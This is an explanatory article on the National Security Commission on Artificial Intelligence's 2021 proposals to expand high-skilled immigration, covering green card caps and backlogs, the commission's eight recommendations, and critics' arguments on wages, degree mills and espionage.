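# The National Security Commission on AI on Immigration and AI Talent

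## The commission and the immigration system it wanted to change

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary federal body that advised the President and Congress on how the United States should develop artificial intelligence (AI) for its security and defense. Congress created it in 2018, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and it worked from March 2019 until it closed in October 2021. Its final report came out in March 2021, with 16 chapters on subjects from autonomous weapons to chip factories. In the chapter on talent, the commission asked the government, on national security grounds, to admit and keep far more foreign scientists and engineers.

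### Mandate and members

The *Preface* to the commission's final report lists the subjects that Congress assigned in Section 1051 of the act, including national competitiveness, research investment, workforce and training, the risks of military use, ethics, and data standards. Immigration is not on the list, but the commission took it up as a workforce issue.

As a federal advisory committee, the commission could make recommendations but not pass laws. It drafted bill text and executive orders, but a member of Congress had to introduce the bill text and both chambers had to pass it. This limit matters for immigration because the annual number of green cards (the common name for lawful permanent residence) is set by statute, and no agency can raise it alone.

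The commission had 15 members. According to its roster, senior members of congressional committees nominated 12, the Secretary of Defense nominated two, and the Secretary of Commerce nominated one. *Commissioner Bios* lists the positions the members held at the time.

| Member | Position during the commission's work | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt, chair | Co-founder, Schmidt Futures; former chief executive of Google | Rep. Mac Thornberry (R) |
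| Robert Work, vice chair | President, TeamWork LLC; former deputy secretary of defense | Sen. Jack Reed (D) |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (R) |
| Steve Chien | Senior research scientist, Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Rep. Adam Schiff (D) |
| Mignon Clyburn | Principal, MLC Strategies; former communications regulator | Rep. Frank Pallone (D) |
| Christopher Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of the intelligence agencies | Sen. Mark Warner (D) |
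| Kenneth Ford | Chief executive, Institute for Human & Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce Committee |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | Sen. John Thune (R) |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | Rep. Adam Smith (D) |
| Andrew Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Rep. Greg Walden (R) |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm | Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross |
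| William Mark | Head of computing research, SRI International | Defense Secretary James Mattis |
| Jason Matheny | Founding director, Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Sen. Richard Burr (R) |
| Katharina McFarland | Chair, Board of Army Research and Development, National Academies | Sen. Jim Inhofe (R) |
| Andrew Moore | Head of AI, Google Cloud | Defense Secretary James Mattis |

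Four of the 15 commissioners worked for Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which later contributed to a complaint about commercial interests. The members reached consensus on the final report, so appointees of both leading Republicans and Democrats backed its immigration proposals.

### How immigration entered the commission's work

The commission raised immigration early, in the *Interim Report* (2019) it sent to Congress that November. It noted that universities did not have enough faculty to teach the students who wanted to study computer science, and that the American AI talent pool "depends heavily on international students and workers". For the second point, it cited research finding that most people in AI-related jobs and AI-related graduate programs in the United States came from other countries. It also cited a survey in which about one third of AI researchers worked for an employer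 based outside the country where they had earned their doctorate. People this mobile could go elsewhere, and the commission advised "strengthening high-skilled immigration opportunities", but it did not specify a visa category or a number.

In the same document, sixteen months before its final report, the commission also said it was considering closer scrutiny of Chinese researchers with certain risk indicators during the visa process. It also worried that imprecise investigations could make whole groups of people feel under suspicion because of their ethnic or national origin.

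The second interim report, *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (October 2020), made 66 recommendations. In the opening letter, the chair and vice chair listed "recruiting the best minds from around the world" among the ways to address the shortage of technical talent. The report's summary of its talent proposals covers training for soldiers and officials, government hiring, scholarships, community colleges and retraining for workers. Neither that summary nor the short recap of the two memos from earlier in 2020 includes an immigration proposal. The memos' main talent ideas were a reserve corps of technologists and a digital service academy.

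By March 2021 the subject had become more prominent. Schmidt and Work, in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, wrote that the country had to win the international competition for talent by improving both science education and "our highly skilled immigration system". The action blueprint for Chapter 10, *The Talent Competition* (2021), sets out the detailed plan. The commission asked Congress for a National Security Immigration Act, whose first item was green cards for foreign graduates of American doctoral programs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). It also asked agencies for several changes they could make on their own. CSET, Matheny's center at Georgetown, highlighted immigration's significant role in the report and noted that winning the talent competition was the first of four pillars in the proposed technology strategy.

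### From student visa to green card

An American-born scientist who finishes a doctorate can simply take a job, but a foreign-born classmate needs government permission at every stage, as Connor O'Brien, an analyst at the think tank Institute for Progress, explains in *Closing America's Front Door* (2026).

Foreign students usually come on an F-1 student visa, although some doctoral students come on a J-1 exchange visa. The F-1 allows internships during the degree. After graduation, the student can work in the same field for one year under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and STEM graduates can work for two more. OPT is part of student status, so it requires no separate work visa. According to O'Brien, it brings more college-educated professionals into the American workforce each year than any work visa program does.

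Graduates need another status before OPT runs out. Most try for the H-1B, a temporary visa for specialty occupations, which requires an application from the employer. When the commission wrote, the cap was 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, with 20,000 of them reserved for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Employers asked for more than that every year, so a lottery decided who got them. Universities can hire outside the cap, but a company's AI laboratory generally cannot. One large advantage of the H-1B over a student visa is that the holder may seek permanent residence while in temporary status, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Employment-Based Immigration Policy* describes as "dual intent."

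The alternative is the O-1A, for people of extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics. It has no annual cap. It lasts three years at first, and the holder can renew it a year at a time without limit. An applicant without a major international prize must meet at least three of eight criteria, such as nationally recognized awards, publications in major outlets or original work of major significance. The commission put the number of new O-1 visas at 15,000 to 18,000 a year. It thought the criteria were a poor fit for industry because an engineer who builds important systems but publishes little has trouble proving extraordinary ability.

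None of these visas is permanent. To get a green card, most workers need an employer to sponsor them. The Congressional Research Service described the stages of sponsorship in *The Employment-Based Immigration Backlog*, a March 2020 report to Congress. The employer normally starts by getting the Department of Labor to certify the job, which involves an official finding on the prevailing wage and an attempt to recruit Americans. The employer then files an immigrant petition with U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). Applicants with extraordinary ability can skip the certification and petition for themselves. In 2026 the labor certification stage alone could take two to three years, according to the National Foundation for American Policy's *Employment-Based Immigration Backlogs and Waiting Times* (2026).

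Approval of the petition confirms the worker's place in line for a green card. The government marks that place with a "priority date", usually the day the employer applied for certification. Each month the State Department publishes a Visa Bulletin with a cutoff date for every category and country. A worker whose priority date falls before the cutoff can take the last step and become a permanent resident. Everyone else waits, most of them on H-1B extensions.

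The Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2025) compares the whole route to a funnel, with far more students entering than there are green cards available. The H-1B is the first bottleneck, and the green card caps are the last.

The statutory caps on this route are the same in late 2026 as they were in 2021, but the executive branch has changed its treatment of the earlier steps, most recently with an October 2026 proposal for OPT fees that could reach $100,000 per graduate.

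### The caps, and two graduates with the same degree

In the Immigration Act of 1990, Congress set the present base limit of 140,000 employment-based green cards a year and divided them among five categories. The first (EB-1) is for people of extraordinary ability and for outstanding professors and researchers. The second (EB-2) covers advanced degrees and exceptional ability, and the third (EB-3) covers professionals, skilled workers and some others. Each of these three gets 40,040 cards. The fourth (EB-4), for special groups such as religious workers, and the fifth (EB-5), for investors, get 9,940 each.

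The cap of 140,000 green cards covers the workers' spouses and children as well as the workers. The Congressional Research Service found that fewer than half of the cards went to workers, and the commission cited that finding when it argued for a higher cap. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group critical of the limits, says family members received 59 percent of the cards in fiscal year 2024. At that rate, a cap of 140,000 leaves about 57,000 cards for workers.

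A per-country limit generally allows people born in any one country no more than 7 percent of the 140,000 employment-based green cards, or 9,800, whatever that country's population. Within a single category such as EB-2, the limit works out to 2,803. Both limits can be exceeded when cards would otherwise go unused. In fiscal 2019, Indians received about 17,000 cards in the first three categories, more than half of them in EB-1, which had cards to spare.

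Suppose two students finish doctorates in machine learning at the same university, join the same company and have their EB-2 petitions approved in early 2020. One was born in Iceland. EB-2 then had no backlog for anyone born outside India and China, so a visa number is available to her immediately and only the paperwork remains.

The other was born in India. He has 568,414 people ahead of him, counting family members, and Indians received 2,908 EB-2 green cards in the previous fiscal year. At that rate he would wait 195 years, which is the Congressional Research Service's published estimate. His degree, salary and employer don't affect the wait, and neither would a change of citizenship, because the law uses place of birth.

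The table gives estimated waits, in years, for new applicants. The 2020 estimates come from the Congressional Research Service, and the 2026 estimates come from the National Foundation for American Policy.

| Category | India, 2020 | India, 2026 | China, 2020 | China, 2026 | Most other countries, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | 8 | 4 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| EB-2 | 195 | 179 | 18 | 25 | 0 |
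| EB-3 | 27 | 38 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

By the foundation's count, the Indian EB-2 line grew by 17.6 percent between April 2020 and December 2025, to 731,566 people, even though the estimated wait fell from 195 to 179 years. The 179-year figure matches the result of dividing the line by 4,087 green cards a year, the average for fiscal 2016 to 2018. Dividing by the 2,908 cards of 2019 would give about 252 years.

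Nobody will wait that long. These figures assume that the line moves at a fixed speed, but some people give up and leave for other countries, and extra green cards are available in some years. In June 2026, the Visa Bulletin cutoff for Indians in EB-2 was September 1, 2013, so those reaching the front had waited nearly 13 years. For someone joining the line now, "decades" is a fair description of the wait.

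The wait also depends on the visa category. An Indian-born researcher whose record is strong enough for EB-1 faces a wait of four to five years, which is a burden, but the very long waits fall on capable people with advanced degrees who do not meet the EB-1 standard, or cannot yet prove that they do, as is common just after a doctorate.

Workers waiting for a green card cannot change jobs freely, which weakens their position when negotiating pay. A worker's child who turns 21 before the card arrives can lose legal status. If the worker dies, the family loses its place in line.

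The per-country limit mainly determines who waits. In July 2019 the House voted 365 to 65 for a bill to abolish it for employment-based green cards without changing the total number available. The Congressional Research Service modeled the Senate version, holding the number of new applicants constant. It projected that by 2030 new EB-2 applicants from every country would face a 37-year wait. Under existing law, Indians would wait 436 years and people from most other countries would wait one year. The backlog across the first three employment-based categories would reach about 2.2 million in both cases. Defenders of the limit argue that without it, applicants from two countries, and the information technology firms that employ many of them, would take most of the green cards for years.

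The annual cap causes the shortage. In fiscal 2018 the government approved petitions covering more than 262,000 workers and family members in the first three employment-based categories, but only 120,120 green cards were available. When the pandemic cut family immigration, the law added the unused green cards to the employment-based cap, and from fiscal 2020 to 2024 the government issued about 980,000 employment-based cards, compared with the 700,000 the base cap would have allowed. The National Foundation for American Policy estimates that the backlog still grew from 1.05 million people in April 2020 to 1.26 million in December 2025, and that 79 percent of those now waiting are from India.

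## The commission's argument and its proposals

The commission treated the caps and waits as a security problem because it believed the country with the most skilled people would lead in AI. In the final report it called immigration reform "a national security imperative." It argued that skilled people are scarce, that the United States attracts them better than its rivals do, and that slow and limited visas put this advantage at risk. It added that each researcher who leaves China for the United States also slows China down. It accepted that some foreign researchers could pass technology to rival governments, but it wanted to address that risk without limiting immigration.

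### Scarce talent

The commission (NSCAI) set out its evidence in the footnotes to a January 2021 draft, whose argument about talent is nearly the same as the final report's. Its evidence that AI talent is scarce came largely from CSET research. On one popular jobs website, AI listings grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2017, while the number of people looking for such jobs grew much more slowly. The commission also compared 433,116 open computer science jobs in 2019 with the 71,226 computer scientists who graduate from American universities each year. The jobs figure covers all kinds of computing work, so it is weak evidence of a shortage of AI researchers in particular.

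Estimates of the number of AI experts vary widely with the definition. The commission cited one estimate that about 22,000 people worldwide had doctorates and could do AI research, and another that more than 700,000 people had machine learning skills. Its case for doctoral graduates depends on the smaller group.

The number of American-born students in AI doctoral programs had not grown since 1990. Between 2000 and 2014, Chinese universities increased their yearly output of STEM graduates by 360 percent, to 1.7 million, while American universities increased theirs by 54 percent. The commission thought the United States could keep its lead only by training more people at home or by recruiting and keeping more from abroad. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony* that the country "must move aggressively on both fronts."

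At that hearing, on March 12, 2021, Representative Elise Stefanik cited the commission's finding that the talent deficit was the greatest impediment to being "AI-ready by 2025." Her remark is in the official transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The finding concerned the staff of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies rather than immigration, and the commission's main remedies for it were the digital service academy and the reserve corps.

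### The education half of the plan

Immigration was one half of the commission's plan for national talent, and the other was a second National Defense Education Act, named after the law Congress passed in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Under the commission's blueprint, the National Science Foundation would create 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral positions in STEM over five years, at a cost of $7.2 billion. Students would get full tuition, room and board, plus a yearly stipend of $40,000 for undergraduates and $70,000 for doctoral students. The commission set the doctoral stipend that high to attract Americans who would otherwise go straight from a bachelor's degree to a job in industry.

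The commission also sought money for after-school programs, summer programs and teacher training, and urged state legislatures to require statistics in middle school and computer science principles in high school. Only 47 percent of American high schools offered any computer science at the time.

The commission said that, for the foreseeable future, American schools and universities could not supply enough STEM or AI talent for the economy or for national security. School reform would take many years to produce results, since a 12-year-old who starts statistics needs well over a decade to become a researcher. The fellowships would work sooner, but they would average 1,000 a year. Immigration was faster than education because it could keep people in the country who were already trained.

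### The American advantage in attracting people

The commission's main figure on attracting talent was that the United States had 15 immigrant inventors for every American inventor living abroad in 2013, while Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom all lost more inventors than they gained. The commission thought other countries would find this advantage harder to copy than American money or computer hardware.

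The ratio is good evidence that the United States had long been the preferred destination, but weaker evidence about AI in 2021, because it covers inventors in every field and its two sources came out in mid-2013.

The commission argued that the advantage was slipping because international students were increasingly choosing to study elsewhere or return home. The figures in the draft's footnote are hard to compare across years. The share of students declining American offers to study at home is given as 14 percent in 2016 and 39 percent in 2018, and the share choosing another country as 19 percent and 59 percent. The 2018 shares add up to 98 percent, so they presumably describe only students who had turned down an American university. The 2016 shares add up to 33 percent and probably measure something else.

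The commission named the green card backlog as one reason people left. Meanwhile, other countries were recruiting AI workers, including immigrants already in Silicon Valley. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Schmidt, at the March hearing, called it "stupid, frankly" to educate a brilliant quantum physicist and then send him to China, where he built a program that competes with American military work. Schmidt wanted people the country had admitted or educated to have a lawful way to stay, subject to good behavior.

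### A dilemma for China

Schmidt's physicist is a loss for one side and a gain for the other, and the commission wanted to reverse that exchange. It argued that if the United States made it easier for Chinese researchers to come and stay, the Chinese government would have two bad choices. It could let them go, which would slow its economy and progress in AI, or it could stop its citizens from studying and working in the United States, which would cut them off from the leading universities and laboratories.

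The commission had some evidence that Beijing cared about losing talent. It quoted a senior Communist Party official who had complained that China lost more top talent than any other country. It also cited a count of about 2,800 Chinese participants in a leading AI conference between 2009 and 2018, about three-quarters of whom were working outside China. Around the time the report came out, Schmidt told Congress that Chinese researchers were "the number one authors on the key papers" and that removing them would hurt American leadership in AI.

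NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, the final report's chapter on keeping know-how out of rivals' hands, puts the share of top Chinese doctoral students who stay in the United States after graduating at 85 to 90 percent. If that is right, a green card at graduation would mostly give security to people who were going to stay anyway. To draw more talent from China, the policy would mainly have to bring in more students, perhaps because they knew a green card was available.

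In its draft, the commission also said the United States should avoid increasing the brain drain from friends and allies, but none of its proposals contains a way to do that. The doctoral green card, for example, would be open to graduates from Canada or Germany on the same terms as graduates from China.

### Protecting technology without closing the door

The commission took seriously the risk that admitting more Chinese scientists could also give China's government more access to American research. It said that China's theft of American technology cost between $300 billion and $600 billion a year. That figure includes hacking, evasion of export controls and business deals as well as espionage, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes through students and researchers.

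Even so, the commission called restricting immigration "far too blunt a tool" for the problem. Restrictions would hurt American research, leave rival countries with more of their own skilled people, and encourage American companies to move laboratories to where the talent was. Google and Microsoft had already opened research centers in China, partly for that reason, and the commission warned that technology would leak more easily from there. American intelligence agencies also have less legal authority to collect information on technology development in China when an American company is doing the work.

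The commission asked for what it called "targeted disentanglement" in NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, which meant cutting ties in key sectors while leaving most research collaboration and trade in place. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) for the technology protection chapter has the details. The measures closest to immigration and university research were these:

- The Director of National Intelligence would build a searchable database of institutions with a history of improper technology transfer, intellectual property theft or cyber espionage. Institutions could appeal their listing.
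- Consular officers would give special review to visa applications from advanced-degree students and researchers with ties to institutions affiliated with the military or intelligence services of designated countries. Applicants who deliberately hid such ties would face a ban on entry.
- Congress would require anyone who recruits Americans for a foreign talent program to register as a foreign agent.
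- Agencies that fund research would use one standard for grant applications and would have the staff to check what researchers disclosed about foreign money and positions.
- Universities with federal grants would have to show periodically that they followed good cybersecurity practice. The commission thought this might matter most, since a thief who steals a trained AI model has the finished product.

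The commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse China the machines that make the most advanced chips. It also wanted investors from China and Russia to disclose more of their stakes in American technology companies.

The commission presented the special visa review as an update to Proclamation 10043, a May 2020 order that suspended student and exchange visas for Chinese citizens linked to their government's strategy of merging military and civilian research. The commission's version would apply to any country the U.S. government designated and would depend on the applicant's institution. Louie said in the Inquirer's *US doubles down on protecting university research from China* that the commission preferred individual judgment because it wanted to avoid a "sledgehammer approach." He added that, without guidance, some nervous university presidents had kept Chinese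 nationals off research projects altogether.

This is a coherent answer to the objection, but it depends heavily on how well the government can tell risky applicants from the rest. The commission noted that visiting scholars from Chinese military institutions often obscure where they work, for instance by giving an alternate name for their university. The database was meant to catch such cases, but it would miss a student with no military ties who came under pressure later.

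### Eight proposals

The commission asked Congress to pass a National Security Immigration Act with four parts, and it gave four more tasks to the executive branch.

| Proposal | Who would act | Legal step |
|---|---|---|
| Green cards for STEM PhDs | Congress | Amend 8 U.S.C. 1151(b)(1), which lists immigrants outside the caps |
| Twice as many employment-based green cards | Congress | Change "140,000, plus" to "280,000, plus" in 8 U.S.C. 1151(d)(1)(A) |
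| Entrepreneur visa | Congress | Create a visa for founders |
| Emerging and disruptive technology visa | Congress | Create a temporary visa outside all other caps |
| Wider O-1A criteria | USCIS | Issue new guidance and start a change to the regulation |
| International Entrepreneur Rule | President and USCIS | Put an existing regulation to use and publicize it |
| Easier job changes | USCIS | Clarify and loosen the rules for workers on temporary visas |
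| Recovery of unused green cards | Departments of Homeland Security and State | Review existing powers, and go to Congress if they fall short |

### Green cards for doctoral graduates

The commission called its proposal for doctoral graduates "admittedly bold" and "a very aggressive maneuver" to win a larger share of the world's STEM talent. A foreign graduate would qualify by meeting four conditions:

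- a doctorate in a STEM-related field from an accredited American institution;
- a program that was residential, or partly residential and partly remote;
- a job offer in a STEM-related field;
- no national security risk, after vetting that the FBI and the intelligence agencies would support.

These green cards would not count against the annual cap or the per-country limit. An Indian-born machine learning graduate who faced a 195-year wait in 2020 would therefore get a green card on the same terms as a classmate from Iceland.

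Under the commission's proposal, a new STEM PhD would need a job offer to get a green card, and a degree earned entirely online would not qualify. Graduates with only bachelor's or master's degrees would not be covered. These terms are narrower than the commission's own heading, which promised green cards to "all students" graduating with STEM PhDs. The Washington Times also described the

proposal more broadly, reporting that Louie recommended a visa for anyone with a doctorate in science, technology or another critical field. Such plans are popularly known as "stapling a green card to the diploma," which implies that the diploma alone is enough.

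The commission defended the idea partly by pointing out that the Senate had already passed a broader one in its 2013 immigration bill. That bill would have exempted from the green card caps everyone with a STEM master's or doctorate from an American university, and people with a doctorate in any field from anywhere in the world. The commission's plan was narrower in both respects.

The National Foundation for American Policy estimated that green cards for STEM PhDs would number about 10,000 a year, or roughly 7 percent of the existing employment-based cap. The commission gave only the number of foreign students enrolled in science and engineering in 2018, which included 233,600 graduate students, and warned against assuming that all of them would qualify. Critics who treat the plan as covering all of these students greatly overstate its size.

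The blueprint did not define a "field related to" STEM or explain what would count as a security risk. A loose definition of the field would let in more people than the commission intended, and a strict security standard could exclude many of the Chinese graduates it hoped to keep.

### A cap of 280,000

The second part of the act would double the statutory cap on employment-based green cards. The commission argued that this would shorten the backlog and give workers more freedom to leave a bad employer or ask for higher pay. If employers could sponsor people for green cards more easily, the H-1B could go back to serving temporary needs.

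Family members would still count toward the cap under the amendment. If they took 59 percent of the cards, as they did in fiscal 2024, a cap of 280,000 would leave about 115,000 for workers. The commission wanted "an emphasis" on STEM and AI, but its amendment contains no such preference, so the extra cards would go to the existing categories.

The per-country limit would also remain at 7 percent, which makes the effect on Indians hard to predict. If India's yearly number of EB-2 cards doubled from the 2,908 of fiscal 2019, an Indian who joined the line in 2020 would still wait about 98 years. But the limit doesn't apply to cards that would otherwise go unused, and most other countries had no EB-2 line at the time. If every additional EB-2 card went to Indians, the wait would fall to about 13 years. The actual wait would be somewhere between the two, depending on how many people from other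 countries applied once more cards were available.

### Two new visas

The commission wanted an entrepreneur visa because the existing categories suit employees, academics and wealthy investors. It cited research showing that foreign doctoral students are more likely than their American classmates to want to found or join a startup, but less likely to do so after graduating. One reason is the H-1B visa, which ties its holders to an employer. The EB-5 investor green card required an investment of at least $900,000.

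Founders would get a limited trial period to build a company that offered a "significant public benefit." The government would screen them by their ability to attract investment and create jobs for Americans, possibly favoring regions with high unemployment. It would give priority to founders in AI and other fields on a list that the National Science Foundation would update every three years. The commission did not set a minimum investment or an annual number of visas.

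The emerging and disruptive technology visa would cover a wider group. Every three years the National Science Foundation would identify critical technologies, and students, researchers, entrepreneurs and technologists in those fields could apply. The commission borrowed the idea from Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had called for a special AI visa in *Wired* in 2019. The program could adapt quickly because the foundation could add a field without waiting for Congress to change the law. But the visa would be temporary, and holders who wanted to settle would still need a green card. Those without an American STEM doctorate would usually have to wait for one under the caps.

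### What agencies could do alone

The O-1A has no annual cap, so USCIS could approve more people without a new law by interpreting "extraordinary ability" more generously. The commission asked the agency to explain what counts as a major outlet, a nationally recognized prize or original work. It noted that if a paper in one of the top five journals in a field counted as publication in a major outlet, many PhD graduates would probably meet that criterion. It also wanted USCIS to give more credit for work in industry, including that of top engineers who never finished college. Applicants must meet three of eight criteria, and the commission wanted the agency to lower that number. This would require a formal change to the regulation, which takes longer than issuing new guidance.

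Under the International Entrepreneur Rule, the government could already use its parole power to let some foreign founders stay temporarily. The commission asked the President to announce that the administration would use the rule, and asked USCIS to give priority to AI and other STEM fields. The commission regarded the rule as a substitute for the entrepreneur visa, writing that legislation would be preferable but had "so far proven politically infeasible." There is good reason to want both the rule and a visa, because a later administration can withdraw a regulation more easily than Congress can repeal a visa category.

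Making it easier to change jobs would help workers already waiting for green cards. A 2016 regulation let workers on H-1B, O-1 and some other visas get a one-year, renewable permit to work for any employer, but only in "compelling circumstances" such as serious illness or employer retaliation. The commission found these grounds too narrow and too vague. It asked USCIS to clarify when workers may change jobs, and to give them more flexibility when an employer withdraws a petition, closes, downsizes or is sold.

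The last proposal concerned green cards that Congress had authorized but agencies had never issued. Agencies try not to exceed the annual caps, so they tend to issue fewer cards than the caps allow. According to the commission's footnote, about 506,000 employment-based cards had gone unused by 2009. Congress recovered about 180,000 through special laws, which left more than 326,000, or over two years' supply under the present cap. The commission wanted those cards to go first to the highly skilled immigrants who had waited longest.

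The commission was less sure that agencies could do this by themselves. In the January draft, it told the two departments to use the authority they had to grant the lost cards to people in line. In the final blueprint, it asked them to publish a yearly count and to review whether they had the power to issue the cards outside the caps. If they did not, they were to ask Congress for another special law.

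## The objections and the evidence on each

Most of the best-known critics were attacking the H-1B, a bill in Congress or green cards for foreign graduates in general, rather than responding to the commission. Some made their arguments before its final report came out. These arguments still apply to the commission's plan, but to some parts much more than others.

### Pay and jobs for Americans

People who object on labor grounds first question whether there is a shortage. They argue that employers who say they cannot find workers usually mean they cannot find them at the pay they want to offer. Law (2021), in *Why Don't They Just Get in Line?*, made this case to a House subcommittee eight weeks after the commission's final report, speaking for the Center for Immigration Studies, which wants less immigration. He did not mention the commission. Among programs for skilled workers, he criticized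 the H-1B and OPT.

Law, a former USCIS official, told the subcommittee that most capped H-1Bs went to workers at the two lowest of four official wage levels, which then stood at the 17th and 34th percentiles of local pay for the occupation. Companies that rely heavily on H-1B workers must try to recruit Americans first, unless they pay those workers at least $60,000. Law said 99 percent of these companies used that exemption. He also said OPT workers cost 10 to 15 percent less than comparable Americans because they are exempt from payroll taxes.

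Matloff (2025), in *The Costs of the Foreign Student Influx*, comes closer to the commission's main proposal, although he does not mention it either. Matloff, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, quotes an internal National Science Foundation memo from 1989 that recommended "permanent resident status to foreign students successfully completing Ph.D degrees". The official who wrote it expected the newcomers to hold down doctoral salaries, and accepted that Americans would then have less reason to earn doctorates. If that is right, the two halves of the commission's plan conflict, since its $70,000 stipends would draw Americans into doctoral programs while its green cards would lower their pay afterward. But the memo shows only what one official expected, and Matloff does not estimate how far doctoral pay fell.

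Other critics objected to a broader plan than the commission's. Irving, writing for NumbersUSA, which also wants lower immigration, objected in *American Competitiveness Legislation Should Help Not Hinder Americans in STEM* to a 2022 House bill that offered uncapped green cards to people with American doctorates or foreign equivalents. The commission's proposal covered only American degrees.

The commission replied that a worker who depends on one employer for a visa and a green card cannot easily ask for a raise. Some of the H-1B's strongest critics agree. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on DOL proposed rule to update the prevailing wage methodology* (2026) cites an estimate that 9.4 percent of visa holders left their jobs in fiscal 2024, less than half the rate for comparable American workers. An H-1B worker who is fired has 60 days to find another job or leave the country.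 The institute, which speaks for low- and middle-income workers, wanted the Labor Department to raise the lowest permitted wage to the local median.

A green card would leave doctoral graduates free to quit their employer, but they would still compete with other workers for the same jobs. For this reason, an article in Compact argues that studies of the H-1B understate its effect on wages when they leave out former visa holders who now have green cards.

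Economists disagree about how much less H-1B workers earn. *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available* (Borjas, 2026) puts the gap at 15.5 percent against comparable American-born workers in private companies. A reanalysis of Borjas's first version by He and Ozimek (2026) of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank that favors more skilled immigration, found a gap of 5.1 percent. It compared wages from the same year and used larger geographic areas. Borjas then changed his own geographic controls, added controls for industry and defended his inflation adjustment, and the large gap remained. Borjas allows that comparing new hires with established staff may account for about three percentage points of it.

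The age pattern matters more for the commission's plan. In He and Ozimek's estimates, H-1B workers aged 22 and 23 earn over 20 percent more than Americans of the same age, and H-1B workers start to earn less than their American peers only at about 34. Nearly 70 percent of the younger lottery winners came through student visas, compared with 10 percent of the older ones. The graduates the commission wanted to keep are therefore mostly in the younger group, where low pay is less of a problem, though neither analysis looks separately at people with doctorates.

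### What happened when the rules tightened

Without changing the law, the Trump administration made the H-1B visa harder to get in 2017. For example, USCIS stopped presuming that an entry-level programming job qualified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on Foreign Labor Markets*. Denial rates rose from about 6 percent in 2016 to 16 percent in 2018.

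Brinatti and Guo (2024), in *Third-Country Effects of U.S. Immigration Policy*, used the change as a natural experiment by comparing nationalities and occupations that it affected to different degrees. The groups that lost most in the United States applied more often to Canada. A 10-percentage-point rise in the denial rate increased applications to Canada by 30 percent. By a rough calculation, Canada gained one application for every four H-1Bs the United States did not issue.

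Brinatti and Guo used Canadian payroll and tax records and found that the companies most exposed to the inflow of immigrants sold and exported more. These companies hired about one additional Canadian-born worker for every two new immigrants, but earnings per Canadian-born worker fell.

For the United States, the two economists used a model of trade and migration to estimate that computer scientists in high-skilled services gained 0.7 percent in economic well-being, while lower-skilled workers in the same industries lost 0.3 percent. The effect on American workers as a whole was close to zero. In a summary for the Hoover Institution, Brinatti explains that trade limited the computer scientists' gain because Canadian companies with more skilled staff competed harder against American ones. Without trade, the gain would have been up to 25 percent larger.

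The study partly supports Law and Matloff, since restriction did help the Americans who competed most directly with H-1B workers, but it helped them by less than one percent and made others worse off. The study covers only about the first two years after the change, and it looks at temporary visas, not green cards. Its model also assumes constant returns to scale, so it captures little of the benefit of new inventions.

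### Immigrants and invention

Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues tried to measure those benefits in *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* (2023). They linked patents from 1990 to 2016 to a commercial database of addresses, birth years and partial Social Security numbers. The first five digits show when the government assigned a number, and a person who received one at 20 or later is probably an immigrant. People identified this way made up 16 percent of inventors and produced 23 percent of patents.

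The economists then looked at inventors who died before 60. Former collaborators' output fell by about 17 percent after an immigrant's death and about 9 percent after an American-born inventor's, relative to similar inventors who had not lost a collaborator. In their 2023 draft, the economists credited immigrants with 36 percent of American innovation, counting both the immigrants' own patents and their help to colleagues. Kermani and McQuade (2025), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration*, give 32 percent from a later version, so "about a third" is a fair summary.

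The one-third figure does not measure what the country would lose without immigrants or gain by admitting more. Bernstein and colleagues caution that they measured only effects through collaboration and cannot say how more immigrant inventors would affect Americans overall. They also cite contrary results, including a study in which companies that won H-1B lotteries were no more innovative than those that lost, and another in which an influx of Soviet mathematicians made American mathematicians less productive. Patents are also a poor record of AI research, since much of it appears in papers and code.

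In an earlier report for the Economic Policy Institute, Matloff found that former foreign students were no more talented than their American peers. His finding and that of Bernstein and colleagues can both be true, because he studied students who stayed to work and they studied inventors.

### Universities that sell residence

Some supporters of immigration oppose granting green cards automatically to foreign graduates of American universities. The Economic Innovation Group's *Debunking high-skilled immigration myths* predicts that this would encourage "degree mills". When Britain let graduates stay for two years, foreign enrollment jumped, mostly at lower-ranked universities. An Australian government review found "ghost schools" whose students never attended class, and more than half of graduate visa holders in Australia worked well below their skill level. Permanent residence in the United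 States would be a stronger incentive than either country offered. The group adds that the policy would hand immigration decisions to admissions offices.

The group was writing about diplomas of every kind. The commission's plan is harder to abuse because it requires a job offer and covers only doctorates, which take years and for which a university must find a supervisor. Its weak point is that "accredited" covers far more institutions than the leading research universities. If Congress extended the offer to one-year master's degrees, the British and Australian experience would become much more relevant.

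### Espionage

The commission wanted to expand immigration through graduate study in STEM fields. In May 2020, nine months before its final report, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the SECURE CAMPUS Act, which would have denied Chinese nationals visas for such study. He argued that American universities were training China's best minds to go home, compete with American companies, steal their property and design weapons. A ban has one advantage over the commission's plan, because it doesn't require anyone to tell safe applicants from risky ones.

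The same worry came up in 2022. The American Institute of Physics reported that Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, objected to the House bill's uncapped green cards, citing concerns about China.

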